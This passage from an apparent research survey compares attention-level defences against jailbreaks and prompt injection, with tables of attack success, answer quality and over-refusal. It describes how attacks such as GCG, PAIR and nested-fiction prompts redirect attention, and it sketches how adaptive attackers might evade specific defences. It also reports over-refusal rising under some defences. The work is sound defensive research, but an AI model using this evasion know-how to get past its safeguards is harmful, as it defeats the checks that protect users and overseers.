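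An operator doesn't know in advance which tokens are hostile, or whether any are. Hijacking Suppression doesn't require this knowledge, because it ranks everything the user wrote. It only needs the position where the user's text ends and the template begins, which is available because the software inserts the template itself. In a successful suffix attack, many of the strongest contributions probably come from the suffix. But the defence also weakens the strongest contributions from harmless text in ordinary prompts, so it is only practical if the model still works well when they are weakened.

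The table shows results before and after the edit. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to an older model's, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | GCG success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

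The attack success rate starts at 60% because of how the researchers chose the test prompts. For each model they took 1,500 GCG prompts, of which 60% had succeeded, 20% had failed and 20% were borderline. On average, a suffix made for one request worked on only 11% of harmful instructions in Gemma2, 35% in Qwen2.5 and 2% in Llama-3.1. The results are best read as the share of known successes that the defence blocks, which is about 84%, 73% and 61% respectively, or slightly more if some of the other prompts began to succeed.

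These results also suggest that a suffix's own content matters to the attack, beyond drawing attention away from the request. Hijacking Suppression shrinks the suffix's contributions after the softmax, so the attention it removes doesn't go to any other token. Most of the attacks fail even though the request gets no extra weight within an edited layer. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the edit changes the template tokens' vectors, and later layers may then attend more to the request.

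### Attention Sharpening

Hu and colleagues proposed Attention Sharpening to counter the loss of attention to harmful requests that they had measured during jailbreaks. It divides a head's raw scores for the prompt by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the softmax. For an answer position $i$ and a prompt token $j$, the new weight is

$$A'_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{t \in P} A_{it}\Big) \cdot \frac{e^{z_{ij}/T}}{\sum_{t \in P} e^{z_{it}/T}}$$

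where $P$ is the set of prompt positions and $z$ are the raw scores. The first factor keeps the prompt's total share of attention the same, so sharpening only redistributes attention within the prompt. There is no selection of heads or tokens.

Setting $T = 0.5$ squares the ratio between any two prompt tokens' weights. In the example below, a head gives half of its attention to the prompt and the rest to the answer so far.

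| Prompt token | Request ahead: before | Request ahead: after | Attack ahead: before | Attack ahead: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Attack text | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Sharpening favours the token that already has the largest weight. Because the formula compares single tokens, a request can lose attention to a suffix even if the request has more in total. Suppose ten request tokens have weights of 0.03 each and one suffix token has 0.10. Sharpening reduces the request's share of their combined attention from 75% to 47%.

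Hu and colleagues allow for two outcomes. If attention concentrates on the request, the model may recognise the harm and refuse. If it concentrates on the attack text, the model may miss the request and so fail to give a harmful answer. Attention can also concentrate on an attention sink, such as the first token. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 each to the request and the attack suffix, then at $T = 0.5$ the first token's share rises to 0.82 and the other two fall to 0.09 each, so the head passes on less from both.

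A fall in attack success therefore can't confirm that sharpening works by restoring attention to the request, since all three outcomes could cause that fall. Attacks do sometimes fail because the model loses the request. *When Efficiency Meets Safety* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines compressing the stored keys and values of earlier tokens to save memory. Some attacks failed because they drew so much attention away from the harmful request that the compression discarded it.

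Two measurements would help separate the explanations: the attention rate under sharpening, and the proportion of failed attacks that end in a refusal rather than an irrelevant answer. Hu and colleagues measured the attention rate for two other defences, but they report only attack success and answer quality for their own.

Concentrated attention is also not necessarily safer than widely spread attention. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TERM* that harmless prompts can spread attention widely, while malicious prompts with short templates or encoded instructions can concentrate it.

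### Results against two other defences

Hu and colleagues compared sharpening with two defences that alter the prompt. Token Highlighter uses gradients to find the tokens that contribute most to a jailbreak and shrinks their embeddings. SmoothLLM runs the model on 20 randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results. The test used prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking that had all succeeded against the undefended models. The table gives averages over four models.

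| Defence | Attack success | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Attention Sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

Token Highlighter did slightly better than sharpening on both measures, though the order varied by model. On Llama-3.1-8B, 47% of attacks succeeded against sharpening and 28% against Token Highlighter, while on Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 53% and 64%. Sharpening has the advantage of not needing gradients, which take extra memory.

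The comparison with SmoothLLM is harder to interpret. The team meant to tune the defences so that attacks succeeded about equally often against each, but even the mildest of the three SmoothLLM settings tested blocked many more attacks than sharpening did. Stronger sharpening would also have blocked more attacks, but it would have lowered answer quality further. The table therefore doesn't show which of the two would give better answers at the same level of protection.

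### DETAM

Li, Jiang and Wei (2025) attribute jailbreaks to "focus loss", in which training for helpfulness makes a model attend to everything in the prompt when safety requires it to concentrate on what the user really wants. Their defence, *DETAM*, first looks for heads whose attention differs between successful and failed defences. For each head, they compute

$$S = \frac{A(P) - A(T)}{A(P)}$$

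where $A(P)$ is the head's average attention to a token of the underlying request and $A(T)$ is its average attention to a token of the attack text. They average $S$ over prompts that the model refused, subtract the average over prompts where it complied, and keep the heads for which the difference is large.

For example, a head might give request tokens 0.02 each and attack tokens 0.01 each when the model refuses, and the reverse when it complies. $S$ is then 0.5 and −1, a difference of 1.5. One drawback is that $S$ has no lower limit, so a head that hardly attends to the request can get an extreme score from tiny changes in attention. Weights of 0.0001 on a request token and 0.001 on an attack token, for instance, give −9.

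When a new prompt arrives, DETAM asks a model to state the user's hidden intention in at most 20 tokens and locates the matching part of the prompt. It then increases attention to those tokens in the selected heads, but only while the model produces the first five tokens of its answer. According to the paper, this multiplies the tokens' attention weights by a factor $\beta$, set to 5, and rescales all of the head's weights to sum to 1. If a request had 10% of a head's attention, its share would rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%. The printed formula instead multiplies the causal mask, which is normally zero at every position the model can read, so taken literally it would change nothing. Adding $\ln \beta$ to the tokens' raw attention scores would have the described effect, by an equivalence that Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) set out in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference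 Time*.

Li and colleagues tested DETAM on three attacks that search for text to add to a prompt (GCG, DSN and RS). They also tested it on DeepInception, which uses nested fiction, and ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside another task. The tests also included 200 prompts from WildJailbreak, a more varied collection based on real users' tactics. In this table, an attack counts as successful only if an AI judge gave the answer its top score for harm.

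| Model | Prompts | No defence | DETAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Five attacks | 31.8% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | Five attacks | 61.6% | 2.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | WildJailbreak | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | WildJailbreak | 32.0% | 10.5% |

DETAM had the lowest average attack success rate of the seven defences in the study across the five attacks. With Vicuna on WildJailbreak prompts, two defences that add safety text to the prompt did slightly better than DETAM, at 8.5%. DETAM also reduced the success rate of a backdoor trigger in a poisoned Llama-2 model from 100% to 8%, as measured by the looser method of matching refusal phrases.

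### Does DETAM show that lost attention causes jailbreaks?

DETAM comes close to the best experiment for distinguishing redirected attention from other explanations of why these attacks work, because it returns attention to the request while leaving the attack text in place. With DETAM, DeepInception's success rate on Vicuna, measured by phrase matching, fell from 90% to 0%, and ReNeLLM's fell from 89% to 6%. If these attacks worked only by making the model prioritise helpfulness over safety, extra attention to the request should not have reduced their success so much.

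However, DETAM multiplies attention by a fixed factor, however much the attack took away from the request, so it may raise the request's share of attention well above its normal level. That could cause a refusal even if the attack hadn't worked by redirecting attention. It also seems to make the model refuse harmless prompts. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look alarming, Llama-2's false refusal rate rose from 32.0% to 66.4% with DETAM. Two competing defences did worse, at about 78%. But on a harder set of such prompts, the rate fell from 92.3% to 85.7%.

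The choice of heads may matter less than DETAM's design suggests. On Llama-3-8B, DETAM reduced the success rate of the RS attack from 96% to 4% using heads selected in Llama-2. Random heads reduced it to 22%, so most of the protection did not depend on the selection. The transfer from Llama-2 is puzzling because Meta trained the two models separately, and a head in one has no obvious counterpart at the same position in the other. Perhaps the layers matter more than the particular heads. Comparing the selected heads with random heads from the same layers could test this.

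### Quality loss as more heads change

Editing more heads improved DETAM's protection at first. When Li and colleagues lowered the threshold for selecting heads from 0.25 to 0.15 in Llama-2, the DSN attack's success rate fell from 40% to 25%. These figures are not directly comparable with the main test, where the attack succeeded only 18% of the time on the undefended model. When they edited still more heads, measured attack success rose again because the model began to write incoherent text, which phrase matching counts as compliance. Li and colleagues report that the damage is worse in models without safety training, such as Vicuna.

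At the chosen setting, ordinary answers got slightly worse. The share of prompts for which Llama-2 followed every formatting instruction fell from 29.4% to 26.6%.

Zeng and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they changed value vectors to make models obey system instructions over conflicting user instructions. Editing all heads instead of selected ones hardly improved obedience, but it raised the rate of repetitive, broken output from 0.02% to 0.29%. This is a reason to edit fewer heads, even if choosing them at random would provide much of the protection.

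### Running costs and adaptive attacks

| Defence | What it changes | When it acts | Must locate the request | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking Suppression | Strongest 1% of contributions | Template tokens | No | None |
| Attention Sharpening | All weights on the prompt | Every answer token | No | GCG |
| DETAM | Weights on the request in selected heads | First five answer tokens | Yes | None |

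A defence's speed depends partly on when it acts, because editing attention weights usually requires slower attention software, as does reading them for a detector. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, Zeng and colleagues found that this raised the time per token from 10.3 to 24.7 milliseconds, while scaling the stored value vectors took 10.4. Hu and colleagues report no overhead for sharpening, but they counted passes through the model and did not time them. Since sharpening applies to every answer token, it could slow the whole answer unless someone writes a fast version. Hijacking Suppression and DETAM need the slower software only briefly, but asking a model for the user's intention doubles DETAM's inference time. Li and colleagues suggest using a small separate model for that step.

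Only Attention Sharpening was tested against an attack designed for it. Hu and colleagues ran the GCG search directly on sharpened models. The attack's average success rate over the four models was 42% without the defence, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Most of the reduction came from the more vulnerable models. At the lowest temperature, the success rate fell from 63% to 11% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 11% to 9% in Llama-3.1-8B. The lowest temperature also reduced the quality of ordinary answers.

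Even this result may overstate the protection. GCG uses gradients to choose its tokens, and a very sharp softmax can make those gradients almost vanish, so the search might fail even when effective suffixes exist. An attack that doesn't use gradients, such as PAIR, would avoid this problem, but Hu and colleagues did not run one adaptively.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested Hijacking Suppression only on existing prompts made for undefended models. They also developed a version of GCG that hijacks the template tokens more strongly, but did not test it against the defence. An attacker who knew about the 1% limit might look for a suffix that spreads its influence over many weaker contributions.

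DETAM has a different weak point, because the model that identifies the user's intention also processes the attacker's text. A prompt that caused that model to misidentify the intention would make DETAM boost the wrong tokens. A request split into scattered fragments might leave DETAM with no clear passage to boost.

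## Training attention heads to keep refusing

DETAM and the other run-time edits apply rules that their designers fixed in advance. Training can instead use examples to determine which heads to change and by how much, or it can make refusal depend on more heads. Some training methods change the strength of heads' outputs, and others change which tokens the heads attend to.

### Spreading refusal with head-level dropout

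Huang and colleagues found that refusal weakens when the heads with the largest outputs along the refusal direction are removed. They then checked how jailbreaks affect such heads. In Llama-2, four attacks lowered the combined score of the top eight, though the affected heads varied by attack. An attack based on random search almost eliminated the contribution of a head in layer 12 but increased that of one in layer 16. The researchers reasoned that refusal would be harder to prevent if it depended on many heads.

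Attention head-level dropout (August 2025) switches off random heads during safety training. In each training step on harmful requests, every head in every layer has a 50% chance of being off. The method doubles the outputs of the remaining heads to keep the expected total the same. If refusal relied on a single head, that head would be off in half of the steps, and the model would have to learn another way to refuse. If any one of five heads were enough for refusal, all five would be off in only one step in 32.

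The training data consisted of 256 harmful instructions and a set of ordinary ones, all paired with the model's own responses. Dropout was off for the ordinary instructions, and they made up most of the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}(\text{dropout } 0.5) + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{no dropout})$$

Dropout acts on the heads' outputs, not their attention weights. But the training can also change the query and key matrices, so the finished model may attend to different positions too. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

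The researchers repeated their ablation test after dropout training, and the share of harmful answers rose much more gradually than before as they masked more of the top-ranked heads. They computed a new refusal direction for each trained model, so the flatter curves don't come from masking heads that mattered only in the original model. However, the ranking covers only attention heads that write along the refusal direction. If training moved part of refusal into the MLPs, the curves would also be flatter.

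The next table gives the share of harmful answers under attack, before and after training.

| Model | AutoDAN | AutoDAN, hierarchical version | SI-GCG (a variant of GCG) | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38% → 1% | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen-7B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% → 1% | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

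The models lost little ability. The largest drop on any of seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding was 2.5 percentage points. Refusals of harmless but alarming-looking prompts changed by less than 3 points, although Llama-2 already refused 79% of them.

These improvements are large, but they are relative to the original models, which had not received the extra safety training. Training on the same data without dropout would show how much of the protection comes from spreading refusal over more heads.

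### Repairing the heads behind one attack

In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) look for the heads that a particular jailbreak exploits, whereas head-level dropout treats all heads alike. They mainly target an attack that rewords a harmful request in the past tense. This attack worked on 42% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B.

Researchers reworded 100 harmful requests 20 times each and separated the cases where rewording got past the refusal from those where the model refused both versions. For each group, they used a gradient-based approximation to activation patching to trace the connections between components that most affected the outcome. They kept the attention heads that appeared only in the successful attacks. Llama-3.1-8B had 11 of these.

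Zeroing the chosen heads reduced the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points in the four models tested, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. The chosen heads therefore contribute to the attack, but most of its success remains without them.

Park and colleagues next froze the model and trained a scaling vector $c_h$ for each chosen head, which multiplies each component of the head's output $o_h$ by its own factor:

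$$o'_h = c_h \odot o_h$$

The factors are the same for every prompt and position. They change the strength and direction of the head's output, but not its attention weights.

In the last step, preventative fine-tuning, the researchers trained the whole model to refuse while the scaling vectors stayed in place, then removed the vectors. This is meant to teach the model to refuse without relying on the vulnerable heads. The deployed model contains only the newly trained weights, and the training may also have changed which tokens the heads attend to.

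| Model | Attack success: original | With scaling vectors only | After full ASGuard | Over-refusal: original | With scaling vectors only | After full ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 13% | 8% | 29% | 66% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 37% | 8% | 13% | 43% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 26% | 19% | 71% | 72% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% | 17% | 9% | 44% | 49% | 69% |

The fine-tuning step matters most for preserving general knowledge. In Gemma, the scaling vectors alone lowered the MMLU score from 72.2% to 50.3%, while the full method left it at 72.2%.

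ASGuard raised over-refusal by 18 to 58 percentage points, although Park and colleagues describe it as a surgical repair that minimises over-refusal. The test prompts are deliberately difficult, and ordinary safety fine-tuning sometimes did worse, with an over-refusal rate of 98.5% in Qwen. But the models trained with ASGuard seem to have become much more likely to refuse in general. That would also explain why GCG's success rate fell from 15% to 1% on the Llama model trained against past-tense requests. The vectors' training objective rewards only refusals, so it does not discourage over-refusal.

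### Learning which heads to scale and by how much

ASGuard first chooses the heads, then learns a scaling that is the same for every prompt. AttentionSwitch, which Obidov and colleagues published in November 2026, learns the choice of heads and the scaling together, and adapts the scaling to each prompt. The language model stays frozen.

For a selected head with output $o$ and query $q$ at some position, the new output is

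$$o' = \alpha\, o, \qquad \alpha = \exp\left[\lambda \tanh\left(\frac{\tilde q \cdot w}{\sqrt d} + b\right)\right]$$

Here $\tilde q$ is the query rescaled to a standard size, $d$ is its dimension, and $w$ and $b$ are learned separately for each head. The researchers set $\lambda$ to $\ln 5$, so $\alpha$ lies between one fifth and 5. If the tanh term is 0.5, for example, the head writes 2.2 times as strongly as usual.

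AttentionSwitch multiplies a head's whole output by one positive number. This edits only the head's output, leaving the output's direction and the head's attention weights unchanged. The scaling is applied only while the model reads the prompt, but its effect carries over into the answer through the keys and values stored for the prompt.

Training has three stages:

1. The method scales every head and learns initial values of $w$ and $b$.
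2. It gives each head a selection score, adds random noise to the scores, and scales only the top 20% at each step. The noise makes it try different sets of heads while it updates both the scores and the scaling. Choosing a top 20% has no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation to update the scores.
3. It fixes the 20% of heads with the highest scores and refines their scaling.

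The training examples pair harmful prompts with the model's own refusals and ordinary prompts with its own answers. The table shows results from training on 15 examples of each kind. The researchers measured refusal rates on 2,115 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and on 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording.

| Model | Attacks rejected | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5% → 99.6% | 7.6% → 13.2% |
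| DeepSeek-7B | 61.7% → 92.1% | 18.0% → 17.6% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 43.2% → 91.6% | 4.0% → 4.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 77.8% → 99.8% | 10.8% → 10.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.8% → 99.9% | 2.8% → 4.4% |

Wrongful refusals rose from 19 prompts to 33 for Llama-3.1 but changed little for the other models. Average MMLU scores also barely changed. Models given ordinary safety fine-tuning on the same 30 examples rejected 96.1% of attacks on average, but gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary prompts.

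AttentionSwitch was less effective when attackers ran GCG or PAIR directly against the defended models. The defended models rejected 85% of these attacks on average, compared with 59% for the undefended models. For PAIR on Llama-3.1, the rejection rate rose only from 71% to 78%.

Adapting the scaling to the prompt contributed more than choosing the heads jointly. Average rejection fell from 96.6% to 82.9% with a fixed factor for each head, but only to 92.7% with adaptive scaling and heads chosen in advance. Runs with different random seeds still shared 71% to 79% of their heads, compared with the 20% expected from random selection.

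### Why scaling more heads did worse

Scaling more than about 30% of heads reduced the protection. These are average rejection rates over the five models:

| Heads scaled | 30 training prompts | 120 training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77.6% | 85.8% |
| 10% | 93.2% | 98.2% |
| 20% | 96.6% | 99.1% |
| 30% | 96.4% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 95.4% | 98.7% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 96.7% |

Overfitting is one plausible explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B, scaling 20% of the heads uses about 26,000 parameters, and scaling all of them uses about 132,000. With 30 training prompts, the larger version can fit the examples by scaling heads that have little to do with refusal, which may not help on new prompts.

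The evidence for overfitting is mixed. When the training set grew from 30 to 120 prompts, the gap between scaling 20% and 100% of heads narrowed from 4.3 to 2.3 percentage points, as overfitting would predict. But the relative gap widened. Scaling all heads let through 2.3 times as many attacks as scaling 20% did with 30 prompts, and 3.4 times as many with 120.

Interference between heads could also contribute. Scaling an early head changes the input to every later layer, so the effects become harder to coordinate as more heads are scaled. The models probably did not break down generally, because they still answered about 97% of ordinary prompts when AttentionSwitch scaled every head, whereas editing too many heads with DETAM made the text incoherent.

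Obidov and colleagues did not test the cause. Comparing errors on the training prompts would help identify it. If scaling all heads fits those prompts better but does worse on new ones, overfitting is the likely explanation. If it does worse on both, interference is more likely.

### Penalising differences in attention to sinks

When a company lets customers fine-tune its model, a few harmful examples in a customer's data can also undo the model's safety training. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on attention patterns to this fine-tuning, which is meant to prevent such damage. The method is not meant to stop jailbreak prompts.

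They define the sink as the token that receives the most attention over all heads. A head's sink value $s_h$ is the average attention weight that the other tokens give to it. The researchers measure this on harmful requests with harmful answers, and on harmful requests with refusals. The difference is the head's sink divergence:

$$d_h = s_h(\text{harmful answers}) - s_h(\text{refusals})$$

The fine-tuning objective adds a penalty for positive divergences to the loss on the customer's data:

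$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + \frac{\lambda}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \max(0, d_h)$$

$H$ is the set of all heads, and $\lambda$ is normally 300. If three heads had divergences of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01, the negative value would count as zero, so the average penalty would be 0.01. Multiplying by $\lambda$ would add 3 to the loss. The method therefore penalises only heads that attend to the sink more with harmful answers than with refusals.

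The penalty applies to where attention heads attend, but training can reduce it by changing any of the model's weights. In the main test, 10% of the 1,000 training examples were harmful and the rest were school maths problems.

| Model | Harmful answers: ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers: Surgery | Maths accuracy: ordinary fine-tuning | Maths accuracy: Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.6% | 8.9% | 64.7% | 68.5% |
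| Gemma-2-9B | 27.3% | 8.2% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 11.3% | 90.7% | 89.7% |

The best of six competing defences left 14.8% of Llama's answers harmful. Surgery adds about three minutes to an 11-minute training run.

The explanation for these results is less convincing than the results. Liu and colleagues propose that heads with positive divergence are the ones that learn harmful behaviour. But when they raised the share of harmful training data from zero to half under one of the competing defences, the number of such heads rose only from 553 to 580. The paper also contradicts itself about the effect of disabling these heads, which reduces harmful behaviour according to a heading and a figure caption but increases it according to a sentence in the text.

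Response length could also affect the measurement, because refusals tend to be shorter than harmful answers and attention to the sink can vary with position. Reversing the sign of the penalty would be a useful test. If the reversed penalty protected the model equally well, the direction of the difference in sink attention would not explain the benefit.

### Training the heads with the least conflict

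Safety training often makes a model worse at other tasks. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, try to avoid this by training only the heads where the two goals conflict least. Their method, CAST (Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning), gives each head a conflict score before training:

$$C_h = \frac{1 - \cos(g_{\text{safe}}, g_{\text{util}})}{2} \cdot \exp(R_{\text{util}} - R_{\text{safe}})$$

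The vectors $g_{\text{safe}}$ and $g_{\text{util}}$ are the gradients of the safety and general-ability objectives for that head. The first factor is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. $R_{\text{util}}$ and $R_{\text{safe}}$ rank the head from 0 to 1 by how much the model's general ability and its refusals, respectively, change when the head is masked. A head whose gradients have a cosine of −0.2, with ranks of 0.9 for ability and 0.3 for safety, scores 1.09. If the cosine were 0.2 and the ranks were swapped, it would score 0.22.

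CAST then trains the 25% of heads with the lowest scores. It changes only their query projections, which determine which tokens they attend to, and leaves their value and output matrices unchanged. In the table, the first number is the average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the second is the average rate at which the model resists harmful prompts.

| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
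|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random 25% | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict 25% | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict 25% | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

Training only the lowest-conflict heads preserved ability best in all three models, but most of the benefit over training every head came from training fewer heads. In Llama, training a random 25% of heads recovered 21 points of ability, and choosing the 25% by conflict score added only 3.5 more. In Qwen and Mistral, training all heads gave the most safety, so the better ability scores came with less safety.

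The advantage of training only the lowest-conflict heads shrinks further with PCGrad, a method that removes the conflicting part of each update. When Cai and colleagues used PCGrad on Qwen, its ability score was 74.1 after training all heads and 74.2 after training only the lowest-conflict ones, though training only those heads made the model slightly safer. Scoring takes about a minute per head, or about 17 hours for a model with 1,024 heads.

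### Do defences have to target attention patterns?

Srivastava and Panda argue that attackers weaken refusal by redirecting attention, but AttentionSwitch suggests that a defence doesn't need to restore which tokens heads attend to. With 30 training prompts, it raised OpenChat-3.5's rejection of GCG prompts from 35% to 95% without directly editing any attention weights.

Strengthening a head's output can make up for lost attention. Suppose a head normally gives half of its attention to a harmful request and contributes 2 units to refusal. If an attack cuts that attention to one eighth and the attack text adds nothing to the head's output, the contribution falls to 0.5. Multiplying the output by 4 restores it to 2. But if the attack text contributes −1, the total is −0.5, and multiplying it by a positive factor can't make the head support refusal. The defence can then only shrink that head's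 output and strengthen other heads.

AttentionSwitch probably strengthens refusal in general rather than reversing the effects of particular attacks. When Obidov and colleagues trained it on harmful requests without any jailbreaks, it still rejected 96.4% of the test prompts. Its success is therefore weak evidence that redirected attention caused the original failures.

Changing what heads write may also change where later heads attend. To test this, a researcher could apply AttentionSwitch while holding the attention weights in every layer at the values they have without the defence. If the model still refused, the defence would not depend on changes in attention. If it complied, the defence would work partly by restoring attention.

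CAST shows that training can also strengthen refusal by changing only which tokens heads attend to. Obidov and colleagues did not compare AttentionSwitch with DETAM or any other attention-pattern edit, so the results don't establish whether scaling head outputs is better than editing attention patterns. Output scaling has the practical advantage of working with fast attention software. AttentionSwitch raised the average generation time only from 197 to 202 milliseconds per sample.

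The case for controlling where heads attend is stronger for prompt injection. If a head attends to both the user's task and an injected instruction, scaling its output by a single factor strengthens or weakens both equally. Editing its attention pattern can reduce the weight on the injected instruction while keeping the user's task.

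## Learned gates that limit attention to untrusted text

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a defence against prompt injection. The software around the model labels every token as trusted, untrusted or template, and each attention head learns how far to shift its attention between these classes. The model can still read a web page, but instructions on the page should have less influence on what it does next.

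### Earlier ways to steer attention

Researchers first raised attention to chosen text to make models follow instructions more closely. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which lets a user mark part of a prompt for emphasis. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights on all unmarked text by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If the marked text had 10% of a head's attention, its share rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 92%.

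The team chose the heads by steering each one separately on small training sets and keeping those that helped on several tasks. Using heads chosen on other tasks, PASTA raised a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's average score on four tasks from 67.3 to 85.9, while steering every head worked less well.

InstABoost steers every head, but more gently. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add the same constant $B$ to the raw attention score of each instruction token, which multiplies its term in the softmax by $e^B$. On 15 tasks, this matched or outperformed PASTA and the other methods they tried. They warn that too large a constant makes the model miss details it needs in the rest of the prompt.

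Both methods use one strength for every head they steer. An assistant that summarises a web page needs some heads to attend closely to the page, so a single strength forces a compromise between safety and usefulness. Shilov and colleagues instead set each head's strength through training.

### How the gates work

Every head has a small table of learned numbers $g$, with one entry for each pairing of the class that is reading and the class that it reads. If $c_i$ is the class of the token at position $i$ and $z_{ij}$ is the raw score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the gated attention weight is

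$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{\sigma(g_{c_i,c_j})\, e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{t \le i} \sigma(g_{c_i,c_t})\, e^{z_{it}}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each entry into a gate between 0 and 1. In the example below, a head initially splits most of its attention equally between the user's request and an injected instruction.

| | Request | Injected text | Template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 45% | 45% | 10% |
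| Gate | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Final attention | 77% | 8% | 15% |

The products add up to 0.585, and dividing each by this total gives the last row. Template tokens gain attention even though their gate is below 1, because only the ratios between gates matter. For the same reason, a head can learn to give untrusted text more attention than before, by setting a lower gate for trusted text than for untrusted text.

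A gate of 0.1 reduces attention to injected tokens without blocking it. For a given query, it has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from every injected token's raw score. An attacker who raised those scores by 2.3 in one head would cancel the gate there, though doing this in many heads at once is presumably much harder.

The software that assembles the prompt labels the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output as trusted, and normally labels tool output as untrusted. A separate template class covers the chat markers and the first token of the text, which is the usual attention sink. Because the software sets the labels, a web page can't change its label by imitating a chat marker or claiming to speak for the user.

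But an injected instruction can still influence the answer indirectly. The model's own tokens can attend to the page through partly open gates, and later tokens then attend to those tokens as trusted text. For instance, if a reasoning model copies an injected instruction into its chain of thought, the copy counts as trusted text.

### Training, and two rival methods

Shilov and colleagues freeze the model and train only the gates. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, with nine gates per head, for a total of 46,080 learned parameters. GPT-OSS-20B has fewer layers but also needs gates for its learned sinks, for a total of 18,432. All gates start out equal, so the model behaves exactly as it did without them until training changes them.

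The training data follow a recipe from Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*. Each example pairs an injected prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. The user might ask for a recipe for the dish named in some data, and the data might read "Omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe and the rejected one is about yoga. The loss, known as direct preference optimisation, is

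$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(s_w - s_l)}\right), \qquad s_k = \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y_k \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the injected prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ gives an answer's probability under the model being trained, $\pi_0$ gives it under the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The scores $s_w$ and $s_l$ measure how much training has raised each answer's probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

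SecAlign uses such pairs to fine-tune the model itself. Its first version always put the injection at the end of the data. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that a model trained this way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's. Putting about half of the injections at the start of the data raised the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. Shilov and colleagues compare their gates with this improved version, which trains 349 million parameters in the same model.

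*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), the other alternative, marks untrusted text by rotating its embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. It splits each of these embeddings into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The new vector has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it. The researchers then fine-tune the model on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. Averaged over several models, attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one injection benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

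With ASIDE, the model has to learn what the rotation means. The gates leave the embeddings unchanged and directly change how much each head reads from them. *LTBD* (2026) also freezes the model, but trains only the embeddings of four markers placed around the instruction and the data.

### Attacks developed against the gates

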